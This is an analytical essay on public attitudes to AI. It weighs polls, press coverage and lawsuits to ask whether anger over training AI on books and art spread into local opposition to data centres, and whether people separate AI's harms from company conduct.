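The method may not support this. The software put "AI is a positive development for art" in the same topic as the opposite opinion, and it put sentences calling AI a threat under "AI as Creative Collaborator". It seems to have sorted the artists' sentences partly by phrasing. A sentence that begins "I agree that" is unlikely to resemble a passage about copyright law, whatever opinion follows. The researchers checked for this by comparing the artists' sentences with 750 short sentences from the public texts,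 and the gap barely shrank. They also found that 84% of 38 comments artists had written in their own words landed in the same region as the template sentences. But those comments were also personal remarks about AI, so their phrasing may have put them there too.

Their evidence on payment is more convincing. For each of five concerns, the researchers used software to find the 150 sentences in the public texts that seemed closest to it. Two language models then checked whether each sentence was really about that concern. For four of the concerns, each model confirmed about three-quarters of the sentences. For payment, both models and human checkers confirmed only 27 of the 150, which suggests that the articles and podcasts rarely discussed paying artists. Consent to training was not one of the five concerns, so the results don't show whether journalists neglected it too.

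Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein also cite research showing that news stories tend to present AI as either a threat to artists or a tool for them. Only 104 of the 252 artists had views that fitted this either-or description. Another 55 thought AI was both a threat to art workers and a positive development for art, and the rest were unsure about at least one of those claims.

### Which stories brought AI training to a wide audience?

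Reporting on pirated books made the issue personal for authors. In September 2023, The Atlantic magazine published a search tool for Books3, a collection of about 183,000 pirated books that developers had used to train AI models. In March 2025 it published one for LibGen, a much larger shadow library. Authors could type in a name to see which titles were included. Most of the British writers who answered the ALCS survey in the summer of 2024 still didn't know whether a model had learned from their work, so the first tool had probably reached few British writers, or few had found their work in it.

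The authors' suit against Anthropic drew more coverage in September 2025, when the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment was for the pirated copies, not for the training, but someone who saw only a headline about a record AI copyright settlement could easily have concluded that training was unlawful.

The craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli began in late March 2025, after OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. News stories described both people's enjoyment of the pictures and the objection that the model was imitating living artists. Unlike the other two stories, this one was about something ordinary users were doing.

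No pollster seems to have asked the same question shortly before and after any of these events. The best evidence is YouGov's British question about scraping. The LibGen tool, the Ghibli craze, Alsup's ruling and the settlement all came between its two surveys, and the answers barely changed. The stories could have had short-lived effects, or effects that cancelled out, but they didn't cause a lasting shift in Britain. American opinion may have moved more, since the lawsuit and the company were American.

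### Did bad press turn people against data centres?

Masley thinks that years of news about local harm explain most of the opposition to data centres. On this account, people kept reading that data centres used disturbing amounts of water and power, and came to see this as the expert view. By the time construction sped up and a company proposed a data centre nearby, they had already made up their minds. Masley lists 16 headlines from outlets such as The New York Times, NPR and the Associated Press, and accepts that some of the stories describe real problems. The Washington Examiner column *Panic! At the Data Center* goes further and blames "misinformation and social panic". *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues instead that noise, higher bills and tax breaks make the opposition entirely predictable.

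Some coverage has been misleading. One headline on Masley's list is The New York Times' "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door". The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished Local News* (2026) explains that the family's well, a thousand feet from a data centre in Georgia, was clogged with sediment. Someone who read only the headline would probably think the data centre had used up the water.

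CJR also reports that most coverage treats data centres as an environmental story, which some local reporters think is a mistake. Diego Mendoza-Moyers, who covers energy in El Paso, Texas, calculated that a planned Meta data centre would use about 400,000 gallons of water a day, less than half a percent of the 110 million the local system uses. Mendoza-Moyers sees the larger story as one of corporate power, because Meta negotiated 35 years of tax breaks from a city desperate for investment. When Mendoza-Moyers interviewed water utility managers who thought the supply was adequate, social media commenters tended not to believe them. Commenters aren't typical readers, but their reaction suggests that more careful reporting may not undo the effect of earlier stories.

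Masley's selection of headlines can't show what coverage was like overall. INK Communications, an American public relations agency, found in late 2025 that media mentions of data centres had risen 115% in a year, but that 80% to 90% of coverage was still neutral or positive. Local opposition had already doubled by then. Not every large newspaper became hostile later. In *The Wall Street Journal Has a Strong Pro-Data Center Bias* (2026), AllSides says that the paper's news stories and opinion pieces tend to favour the industry.

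Neutral stories can still worry people. About half of the coverage in leading outlets that INK examined in late 2025 touched on energy and electricity. A reader might reasonably oppose a new data centre after reading a neutral, factual report that it will use as much power as a city.

### How did a wholesale price become a household bill?

On 29 September 2025, Bloomberg published an analysis of electricity prices at thousands of points on the American grid. It found that the wholesale price at some points near data centres was as much as 267% higher in April 2025 than in April 2020. The wholesale price is what utilities pay power producers, not what households pay utilities. But Bloomberg's headline was "AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring", so the confusion between the two started with the original article. April 2020 was also early in the pandemic, when demand for power was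 unusually low, which would have made the increase look larger.

Other outlets soon blurred the distinction. Two days later, Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) referred to "power costs" up to 267% higher and mentioned wholesale prices only alongside a chart. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%* correctly specified wholesale prices in the headline but then discussed residents who were struggling to pay their bills. By November, AllSides (2025) had carried a newsroom network's fact-checking brief, which wrongly stated that prices had risen 267% for customers living near new data centres. The brief also left out "as much as", which made the largest increase seem typical.

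Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators used the 267% figure in a letter to technology companies in December 2025. CBS News misreported it as a rise in consumer bills in April 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) wrote that electric bills near data centres had risen "as much as 267%", in an article arguing that data centres were not solely to blame for higher prices. On 5 June, Warren posted on X that people living near a large data centre had seen their bills go up by as much as 267%.

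A week later the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated Warren's post "Mostly False". *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026) reports that Warren's office defended the post by pointing to the CBS and Fortune stories, both published months after the senators' letter. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told McCullough that the cost of supplying power makes up about 30% to 50% of a household's bill. If that cost alone had risen by 267%, the whole bill would have risen by roughly 80% to 134%. But household electricity prices rose by 42% nationally in the five years to March 2026, and by 94% in Washington, D.C., the largest increase McCullough gives.

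Masley says that the 267% increase came from a point on the grid near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. If so, losing the plant could explain much of it. McCullough doesn't mention the plant, but agrees that data centres have raised bills in some regions.

Nobody has measured how many people saw the figure or believed it. More voters came to blame data centres for their power bills while the figure was spreading, but household bills were rising over those months anyway, and people could see that for themselves.

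Opposition also seems to have started growing before the figure existed. It was already higher in Heatmap's August 2025 poll, a month before Bloomberg's article, than in Change Research's poll that March.

How much the misreported figure could have added to opposition since then depends on how much opponents care about electricity prices. Mike Greenfield, whose firm runs Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs". Ansolabehere's survey, reported by the Salata Institute, found that expected quality of life mattered considerably more. Berger reviewed local stories for Media Matters, a group that campaigns against conservative media, in *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* and found residents objecting to much more than power costs.

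### Does coverage cause opposition or follow it?

News coverage of data centres and opposition to them have grown together. INK Communications' *Data Centers Special Report* (2026) found that news coverage rose 51% in six months and local coverage rose 186% in a year. The negative share of coverage rose by more than 10 percentage points over the year. INK sells communications advice to technology and energy companies and keeps its method private, so outsiders can't check these figures. INK's press release, *2026 Data Center Report Analyzes New Challenges Shaping Industry Narratives* (Haughey, 2026), gives the 186% as a six-month rise instead.

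INK itself thinks opposition partly drives coverage. It attributes the growth in local stories to companies proposing data centres in more places and residents resisting them. When hundreds of people come to a rezoning hearing, the local paper writes about it, and readers in the next county may start watching for proposals there. If opposition and coverage increase each other in this way, it wouldn't make much sense to ask which came first.

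Both could also have grown because of something else, such as construction itself. Change Research notes that large projects became visible across the country during 2025, while public hearings were taking place and awareness was rising. In its March 2025 survey, nearly a third of the substantive written comments were about energy demand. Several people named projects in their own area, including Elon Musk's in Memphis, so some voters were worried because of what was happening locally.

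Politicians may have influenced both too. The data blog FlowingData describes a Washington Post analysis of politicians' newsletters and social media posts. Democrats' messages about data centres were already negative in 2025 and became more so. Republicans emphasised the benefits until early 2026, when their messages also turned negative, shortly before the largest jump in Heatmap's polls. But the change among Republican politicians can't explain most of the national shift, because opposition in POLITICO's polls rose much more among Harris's voters than among Trump's.

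Social media data have the same problem. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centres, most from 2025 and January 2026. The number of posts rose sharply from 2025, as did Google searches for "data center". A language model classified 246 posts as against data centres and 96 as in favour, and the posts against drew 8.5 times as many comments as those in favour.

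The ratio of opposing to favourable posts is a poor measure of opinion on Reddit. The researchers counted a post as opposition even if it only reported that a data centre had been rejected, and only 12 of the 96 favourable posts were clear enough for them to sort by theme.

Koyama and colleagues offer good evidence about which news spread. The five phrases that attracted the most engagement in opposing posts came from three stories: Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new data centres, a Wyoming project that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and the head of IBM's doubts that AI spending would pay off. Only the Wyoming story fits Masley's account well. Water and cooling came up more in the comments under those posts.

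The amount of news people have seen also seems to matter less than we might expect. Media mentions of data centres more than doubled in the year to late 2025, but most adults Pew Research Center surveyed in January 2026 had heard little or nothing about them. Around half of voters already opposed a local data centre that winter. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that how much people had heard about AI didn't predict their view of its effect on the country when it controlled for how much they used AI. It didn't publish the same comparison for news about data centres.

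It is hard to tell whether coverage causes opposition by comparing towns with and without a local newspaper. Heath Haussamen, an independent journalist in New Mexico, told CJR that some companies look for towns without one because they face less scrutiny there. Many of these towns also badly need investment, which could make residents more willing to accept a data centre whatever they had read. Even a town with a good newspaper may get no coverage until a project is nearly settled, because many projects are kept secret. In a study of 31 Virginia data centres that CJR cites, at least 25 involved non-disclosure agreements with local governments.

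## Did the anger over books and art spread to data centres?

Writers and artists were fighting AI companies in court before most Americans had heard much about data centres, so the later backlash may have grown out of the earlier one, with the same people turning against data centres too. Alternatively, distrust of AI companies may have fed both disputes without either causing the other. Or the two may have grown separately, one among creative workers and the other among people who live near data centre sites. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

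| Explanation | When opposition grows | Who is opposed | What opponents of data centres talk about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger carried over | To training first, then to data centres | Creators and their supporters before other people | Stolen books, art and music |
| Shared distrust | To both at about the same time | The same kinds of people on both issues | Secrecy, profits and broken promises |
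| Separate growth | To data centres when building speeds up, whatever is happening over training | Often different people on each issue | Water, bills, noise and land |

### Which came first?

The timing of national events fits the idea that the anger spread to data centres. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued several AI companies in 2023 (The Art Newspaper, 2024). Thousands of artists signed a letter against unlicensed training in October 2024 (ABC News' *ABBA, Radiohead and The Cure musicians sign AI protest letter*), and more than 1,000 British musicians released a silent album in protest in February 2025 (OECD's *British Musicians Protest AI Training Copyright Revisions* (2025)). American opposition to data centres then rose steeply between spring 2025 and summer 2026.

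But local campaigns against data centres are older than the national trend. Prince William County in Virginia began amending its plan for the Digital Gateway in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In February 2023 the actor Robert Duvall joined hundreds of other residents at a council meeting in Warrenton, also in Virginia, to oppose an Amazon data centre, according to Food & Water Watch's *Even Celebrities Hate Data Centers* (2026). These residents organised without a dispute about books. Later campaigns seem to have learned mostly from earlier ones. Fortune (2026) describes communities across the country reading about each other's battles over data centres.

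Geography also gives some reason to doubt that the anger spread to data centres. British creators ran one of the most organised campaigns about AI training, but the fastest recorded growth in opposition to data centres was in the United States.

It is harder to use timing to test whether shared distrust explains both kinds of opposition. If so, American opposition to AI training should also have risen in 2025 and 2026, but no pollster seems to have repeated an American question about training in that period. British answers about scraping barely changed, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

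### Are the same kinds of people opposed?

Americans are more divided by party over data centres than over training AI on creative works, which YouGov found Democrats and Republicans almost equally opposed to in 2024. Jones reports that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed a local data centre in Gallup's March 2026 poll. If Democrats had moved their anger from training to data centres, we would expect them to have been angrier than Republicans about training.

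Distrust of technology companies could still explain the difference, because it may have become more partisan between the two polls. The American Prospect argues that Democrats have grown more hostile to the industry partly because its leaders supported Trump financially. A new poll on AI training might show a wider gap between the parties.

People who worry about the environment are also more likely to oppose data centres. Jones found that 78% of Americans who worry about the quality of the environment oppose a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap is much smaller, 73% to 65%, between people who do and don't worry about the availability and cost of energy. These results best fit the view that anger over data centres grew separately from anger over books and art, although people who worry about the environment may also distrust large companies.

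Australian results look more like shared distrust. In the January 2026 survey by Talbot Mills Research, women and older people were more likely to be concerned about AI across the board, including copyright. In a separate Talbot Mills survey of 1,011 people in May, 48% of men but only 26% of women supported a data centre in their local area, and support fell with age. In most American polls, by contrast, young adults are the most opposed, so findings from either country may not apply elsewhere.

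### Do opponents of data centres mention creative work?

Opponents of data centres hardly ever mention books, art or music. None of the main reasons they gave Gallup in their own words was about these subjects. Gallup may have counted a few such answers under general dislike of AI or specific concerns about it, but they weren't common enough to report separately. The National Security Institute couldn't have detected this concern, because the closest of the five factors it asked about was "AI development".

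The pattern on Reddit was similar. Koyama and colleagues used a language model to explain each post's stance, then used software to group the explanations for 243 opposing posts. The largest group, with 43% of the posts, was about water and electricity, and no group was about creative work. Another 34% of the posts were about secrecy and contested approvals, 13% were calls for pauses or other political action, and 8% were about who would benefit and who would pay.

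The method could have missed some posts of this kind. The researchers told the model to treat concerns about resources, costs and health as opposition, but didn't mention the use of people's work. They also found posts by searching for terms such as "data center", so a complaint about AI art that only mentioned servers in passing wouldn't have come up.

Koyama and colleagues also listed the phrases most distinctive of each period, using posts and comments of every stance. "Water usage" was on the list in 2025, while "big tech" and "tech companies" were on it only in the last period, December 2025 and January 2026. If people on Reddit distrusted the companies, they seem to have expressed this later than their worries about cooling and power. None of the listed phrases concerns art or copyright.

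Artists don't seem to talk much about data centres either. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026, and 99% disliked generative AI. The comments it quotes are about permission, lost work and pressure from bosses. But the survey was about workplaces and recruited mainly through Jiang's social network, so it would have drawn out complaints about jobs more readily than about data centres.

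### Who makes both arguments?

People most often raise the two objections together when explaining why they avoid AI tools. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 45 of 210 respondents who gave reasons for not using AI to write code had ethical concerns. These included the environmental effects of training, distrust of the industry, and the belief that training is "basically theft". In *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025), American university instructors also raised both subjects, but the quoted examples come from different people.

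*The Unbearable Lightness of Prompting* (2025), a paper on design education, notes that teachers who refuse to use AI may not separate their environmental reasons from their concerns about plagiarism and authorship. Arguments about water use also reach people with no data centre nearby. A primary school teacher quoted in *Relief or displacement?* (2025) cut back on AI after seeing "some stuff about how much water is used". Someone who already thinks AI pictures are stolen may also object that making them wastes water, and may then oppose data centres as well.

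Campaigners have linked the two issues. The music magazine Negative White, writing about the British creators' protest, accused AI companies of stealing creative work and speeding up climate change, citing data centres' water use and electronic waste. Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group that campaigns against data centres, writes that they power the "AI slop" filling people's feeds and threaten creative jobs.

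Yet of the five celebrities whom Food & Water Watch presents as allies, only the singer SZA complains about AI-generated art in the group's account. She asked fans to stop making AI images of her, and in July 2026 she condemned the pollution from Elon Musk's data centres in Memphis. A month earlier, according to Paste's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out*, she had objected to AI companies training on her songs. We would expect that order if anger over art had spread to data centres, but she is only one person and we don't know which issue she cared about first.

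Other musicians oppose data centres as neighbours or landowners. Brad Paisley and Sheryl Crow supported a petition, which had more than 560,000 signatures by late July, against one planned about 50 yards from Nashville Zoo, according to CoStar News' *Data centers hit sour note with singer Willie Nelson, these other celebrities* (2026). Tanya Tucker was worried about power lines crossing Texas ranches. Willie Nelson, who opposes a project near his home town of Abbott, protested against the Keystone XL oil pipeline and fracking years earlier, according to Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026). His opposition to the project seems to continue those fights over land.

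In Tucson, Arizona, musicians helped to raise money for a campaign against data centres. No Desert Data Center Coalition's *Music Against The Machine!* (2026) advertised six concerts in October, with the proceeds split equally between the performers and the campaign. The coalition's stated purpose was to protect the desert. The musicians may well be angry about AI training too, but playing at the concerts doesn't show that they are.

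The unions' campaigns are mostly separate from those against data centres. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents musicians in the US and Canada, demands consent, credit and compensation in *Human Made Human Paid*, and says it is pursuing them through the courts, contract negotiations and a petition. It is suing Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records for allegedly failing to pay musicians after licensing recordings to the AI music companies Suno and Udio. The union says it isn't fighting technology, which would make it an unlikely ally for people who want to stop data centres from being built.

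### What did Australians think when asked about both?

The most direct evidence comes from focus groups that Talbot Mills Research held in May 2026, because each group discussed both copyright and data centres. Participants, who lived in the outer suburbs of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, wanted artists to be paid, but every group strongly supported building data centres in Australia.

They wanted data centres mainly to keep Australians' data under Australian law and make the country less dependent on other countries. They knew little about how big the centres were or what they were for, and many were hearing about environmental problems for the first time. The security argument persuaded them far more than the claim that Australia would otherwise miss out on the benefits of AI.

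These groups are strong evidence against the idea that anger over training automatically carries over to data centres. People can think that AI companies owe musicians money and still want the companies' data centres in their country. Support for a local site was weaker, with 37% in favour, 40% opposed and 24% unsure in the May survey. A large majority of Australians supported the permission rule, but no majority opposed local data centres.

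The groups do offer some support for the idea that the same distrust lies behind both concerns. Participants had a somewhat negative view of big technology companies, and on both subjects they asked who would profit. One Sydney man hoped the data centres wouldn't all end up belonging to "three multi-billionaires". Most thought it reasonable that operators should pay their full share of new grid connections, just as they thought AI companies should pay creators. In the June groups, people raised environmental concerns without prompting for the first time, and spoke a little more sharply about AI training. Growing distrust could explain both changes, but so could more news about each subject.

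In Australia, AI companies have linked the two issues by offering to spend money on data centres in return for a copyright exception. But Talbot Mills Research doesn't report anyone opposing data centres because AI is trained on creative works, though someone who strongly objected to both might not have wanted to contradict the rest of the group.

### How much overlap would show a link?

A survey that asked the same people about both issues would help, but large majorities overlap even when the views are unrelated. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75% of people want AI companies to get consent and 70% oppose a local data centre. At least 45% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 145%. If the views were unrelated, 52.5% would hold both (70% of 75%).

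Only an overlap above 52.5% would suggest a link. At 60%, for example, 80% of the people who want consent would oppose a data centre, compared with 40% of everyone else. A survey of 1,000 people could easily detect a gap that size. The headline "most people want consent and oppose data centres" would be true whether or not the two views were linked.

The January survey by Talbot Mills Research nearly allows this test. It found that 72% of respondents were concerned about copyright issues from training and 69% about AI's use of energy and water. At least 41% must have had both concerns, and about 50% would have if the two were unrelated. The firm has not published the actual overlap.

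Even an overlap well above 50% wouldn't show that one concern led to the other, because some people worry about everything on a list. The firm could check whether worry about copyright is more closely linked to worry about energy and water than to worry about, say, AI weapons. If not, the overlap would only reflect general unease about AI. Asking about a local data centre would be better still, because someone can worry about AI's water use and not mind a data centre nearby.

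### Why is a data centre easier to fight than a training run?

A developer usually needs permission from local officials to build a data centre. Residents can read the application, speak at the hearing and vote against the officials who approve it. Fortune describes a developer that dropped a proposed 250-megawatt site after protests, petitions and public meetings. The developer blamed changes to the zoning rules, but officials write those rules, and residents can press them to change them.

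A company can train a model without telling anyone, and may do so in another country. No official holds a hearing beforehand, and the company has usually copied the books or songs long before their owners find out. One author has little chance against a company that used hundreds of thousands of books, so creators tend to act in groups. *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) describes lawsuits on behalf of independent musicians.

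Creators have more influence when a government proposes a new law. British lawmakers backed the artists' protest in February 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. lawmakers back artists’ protest against government plans*), and the government later dropped its preferred option. This took a national campaign, though, while opponents of a data centre can fill a town hall with a few hundred people.

The results also differ. A town that turns away a data centre avoids its noise and water use, even if the company builds elsewhere, whereas winning damages doesn't remove what a model learned from an author's book.

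Some people who are angry about AI may oppose data centres because they can join that fight. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that people with no data centre nearby now oppose them as "the embodiment of AI" and think stopping them is the way to stop AI. Vila doesn't estimate how many people think this. Such people might use only local arguments at a zoning hearing to persuade officials. But Gallup's respondents had no official to persuade, and most of those who opposed data centres still didn't mention AI.

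People angry about AI may be more common at hearings than among data centre opponents in general, because attending takes more effort than answering a poll. Researchers could test this by asking people leaving a hearing whether AI companies should need permission to train on books and art, and comparing their answers with those of opponents who stayed at home.

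## Do people separate the harms of AI from the conduct of AI companies?

Some people who oppose data centres would accept one if the company behaved better, so they object at least partly to its conduct. Pollsters have looked for these people by asking whether safety rules, clean power, money or other concessions would change their minds. A change of mind is easier to interpret than a refusal, because someone who still says no may object to AI itself or to the building, or may not believe the company would keep its promises.

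### Would safety rules make people accept a data centre?

The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit whose polls support the case for stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the questions in full. In one question, 57% chose to ban new data centres from their community, while 21% chose to allow them with no new rules on AI, which would leave users responsible for any illegal activity. In another, the alternative to the ban was data centres "with AI guardrails", which could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, and 47% chose the data centres while 38% chose the ban.

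If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of voters, a third of those who had wanted a data centre ban, stopped supporting it once the alternative included rules for AI systems. Those rules would not change a data centre's water use or noise. Some opponents of data centres therefore seem to care about how governments control AI as well as about local effects.

It is harder to tell whether AI harm or company conduct worried respondents, because the guardrails cover both and AIPI didn't test them separately. Transparency rules govern what companies do, while retraining helps people who lose their jobs to AI, however well the companies behave.

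The survey's design probably raised support for the guardrails. The data centre questions came last, after questions about bioweapons, cyberattacks and losing control of AI. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but this question didn't suggest that the rules might cost money or fail to work. The unattractive description of unregulated data centres doesn't seem to have inflated the 57%, though. That month, the National Security Institute asked about a local data centre without mentioning rules and found 65% opposed, although someone can oppose a data centre without wanting a ban.

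AIPI overstates the result in its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*. It claims majority support for data centres with guardrails, but the figure was 47%. It also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one locally, but the only alternative in that question was a data centre without rules. When voters could also choose a ban, 44% of Democrats chose guardrails and 44% chose the ban, while 54% of Republicans chose guardrails.

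### Would clean power make people accept one?

The polling firm Global Strategy Group surveyed 1,003 registered voters for the campaign group Climate Power in April 2026. The firm's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports net support of −9 for a local data centre, +31 for one that runs on clean energy instead of fossil fuels, −18 for one with new gas or diesel generators beside it, and −21 for one with new coal plants. When the question named no power source, net support was much closer to the fossil-fuel figures, so many voters probably assume that a data centre will pollute unless told otherwise.

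Companies have some choice over how they power their sites, so this is partly a test of how people respond to their conduct. But clean power also changed people's other expectations. The share who thought a local data centre would lower their utility bills or leave them unchanged rose from 35% to 53%. Clean power doesn't guarantee either outcome, because bills also depend on who pays for the new plants and power lines. Some voters seem to have liked the sound of the project and so judged everything about it more favourably.

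The power source affects support for AI data centres much more among Democrats. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) shows that net support among Harris's voters rose from −39 for an AI data centre on fossil fuels to +31 for one on clean energy, a 70-point difference. Among Trump's voters it rose from +7 to +19, so Harris's voters were more supportive of a nearby AI data centre than Trump's when it ran on clean energy. This suggests that dislike of AI is not the main reason Democrats oppose data centres, since both versions of the question described the building as an AI data centre.

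The polling firm Savanta surveyed 5,032 adults in Germany, Ireland, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2025), and 72% backed allowing new data centres only if new renewable generation is built to power them. In Germany the figure was 66%, according to Clean Energy Wire. Supporters and opponents of data centres could both favour this condition, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents it would win over.

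### Does it matter who owns the data centre?

Germans care a lot about the owner's nationality. In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten used a conjoint experiment, which shows people hypothetical projects with randomly varied features. A project with an American operator and low electricity prices might appear beside one with a German operator and higher prices. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects support.

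Germans strongly preferred German or European data centre operators to American or Chinese ones. Heering and Voeten describe this effect as large even compared with the effects of substantial electricity price rises and different energy sources. In a separate test, reading about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and technology, raised support for building more data centres only marginally. Germans apparently had strong views on who should run data centres without needing to hear the general argument for sovereignty.

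A preference for German-owned over American-owned data centres is hard to class as a concern about either the harms of AI or company conduct. A data centre uses as much power under either owner, and a company can't change its nationality by behaving better. But people may use a company's nationality to predict its conduct, for example because it affects which country's courts could order the company to hand over data. Australians in the Talbot Mills focus groups similarly wanted data centres at home so that their data would stay under Australian law.

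Most Germans seem open to having a data centre nearby, according to a poll for the digital industry association Bitkom reported by Silicon Saxony. In the same poll, 92% wanted a better explanation of why the country needs new ones. Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from building more data centres, and explaining the need costs them less than changing who owns the centres or how they are powered.

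### Can companies buy support?

In the National Security Institute's June survey, the median non-supporter said it would take a $10,000 tax rebate to win their support for a data centre. The institute estimates that paying this to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That would add roughly 14% to the cost of a typical project, since the 75 that Data Center Watch listed for early 2026 were worth about $1.7 billion each on average. The rebate would win over only about half of the non-supporters, who made up 2,642 of the roughly 3,200 people surveyed, so total support would reach about 59%.

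Richer households named higher prices, but they also have less need of a rebate, so this doesn't mean that they dislike data centres more.

A payment doesn't reduce noise or stop AI from replacing anyone's job. Someone who takes the $10,000 is treating the harm as tolerable if residents get a share of the gains. The 22% who wanted more than $1 million may object to something that money can't fix, or they may have named a huge sum as a way to refuse.

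Community benefits agreements are a more realistic version of the same idea. The developer promises local hiring, infrastructure upgrades and payments to the community before building starts. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 66% of American registered voters would require these agreements. Opponents of data centres also have good reason to support a requirement, because it gives them another chance to stop a project or improve its terms. The 66% therefore doesn't measure how many would accept a data centre in return for these benefits.

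### Why might a campaign group's poll exaggerate the change?

In May, the Rainey Center, an American policy group that blames misinformation for opposition to data centres, told 1,010 voters that many data centres reuse the same water for up to ten years, then asked whether knowing this changed their view. 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less so, which the group published as support swinging by "a net +31 points". Masley cited this figure but later withdrew it because it could include people whose views had softened only slightly.

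The remaining 57% either hadn't changed their view or weren't sure. Some people may also have reported a change because the question seemed to expect one. The Rainey Center would have learned more by telling only a random half of the voters about the water and then asking everyone the same question about support.

The Rainey Center's question about electricity also contains a factual error. It asked how people's views changed on "knowing that tech companies are required" to build their own power, but the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary. The net shift of 22 points is therefore a response to a legal duty that didn't exist.

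The published figures also measure different things, as the table shows, so we can't rank the remedies by size.

| Remedy | Pollster | Main figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety rules | AI Policy Institute | 19 points | Fall in the share choosing a ban when the alternative changed |
| Clean power | Global Strategy Group | 40 points | Rise in net support when the question mentioned clean energy |
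| Reusing water | Rainey Center | 31 points | People who said they had become more supportive, minus those who had become less so |
| Tax rebate | National Security Institute | $10,000 | Median price of support among people who didn't already support a data centre |

On the scale used for clean power, AIPI's guardrails produced a 45-point change, from −36 to +9. A group promoting a remedy can choose whichever scale makes the effect look larger.

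Polls also present remedies as free and certain to work. In practice, companies might delay a remedy, residents might doubt it and someone would have to pay for it. Campaigners rarely mention these problems in their questions, because they would weaken the case for the remedy. Third Way's poll described data centres that would use no water and add nothing to other customers' electricity costs. That sounds like a better deal than clean power alone, yet net support was only +2. Third Way asked about respondents' states, where support is usually higher than in their own communities, so the gap between +2 and +31 is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

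### Do people like AI more than the companies that make it?

Americans like some technology companies a great deal. Blue Rose Research asked 4,655 people about individual companies on 19 and 20 December 2025.

| Company | Favourable | Unfavourable | Hadn't heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Amazon | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Facebook | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 32% | 48% | 19% |
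| OpenAI | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| xAI | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 13% | 79% |

Google and Amazon, which are building some of the largest AI data centres, are far more popular than the companies known mainly for AI. But Blue Rose Research found that only 27% of Americans trust technology companies a lot or somewhat to do the right thing when developing AI. People agreed by 69% to 17% that a small group of private companies shouldn't make the decisions about AI alone. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that voters think big technology companies are a greater threat to the country than the government is.

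Masley thinks the phrase "big tech" explains much of the contrast, because almost any industry sounds sinister with "big" in front of it. People might dislike "big ag" and still like farmers. But the label can't be the whole explanation. Global Strategy Group left out the word "big" when it asked voters whom they trusted to look out for them as data centres go up, and net trust was still −18 for tech companies and −27 for AI companies. Clean energy companies had +18 and local elected officials +11.

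Favourability mostly reflects the services people use, while trust concerns how a company will behave when its interests conflict with theirs. Someone can like Google because its maps are useful and still not trust it to protect the town's water supply. People do seem to separate a company's products from its conduct. Masley is right that few data centre opponents want to punish Amazon simply because of who it is, but Amazon's popularity doesn't show that they trust it to run a data centre near them.

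Opinion of AI itself depends just as much on the question. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier, though some of the change could be chance. Blue Rose Research found that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, yet 69% thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

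Americans have doubts about AI itself as well as the companies selling it. They are about evenly divided on whether they like AI, but they are more pessimistic when asked about its risks, and they tend not to trust companies to handle it well. British opinion looks similar. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons think badly of AI companies, though much less badly than of tobacco and gambling companies. In the King's College London survey, 41% were afraid of AI itself, and 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation.

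### Has the public punished or rewarded one company?

If people judge AI companies by their conduct, a company's reputation should fall when it behaves badly and recover when it makes amends. Anthropic would have been a good test, because it kept a library of pirated books and then agreed to a record settlement in September 2025. But in December, 79% of Americans hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it, so most can't have thought worse of it for the piracy or better of it for the settlement.

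xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the lowest ratings of the three AI developers. People may be responding to the pollution from Musk's data centres in Memphis, or to Musk himself, since X, which he also owns, is rated nearly as badly. One survey can't show which explanation is right. A pollster would need to ask about a company just before and just after a known change in its conduct.

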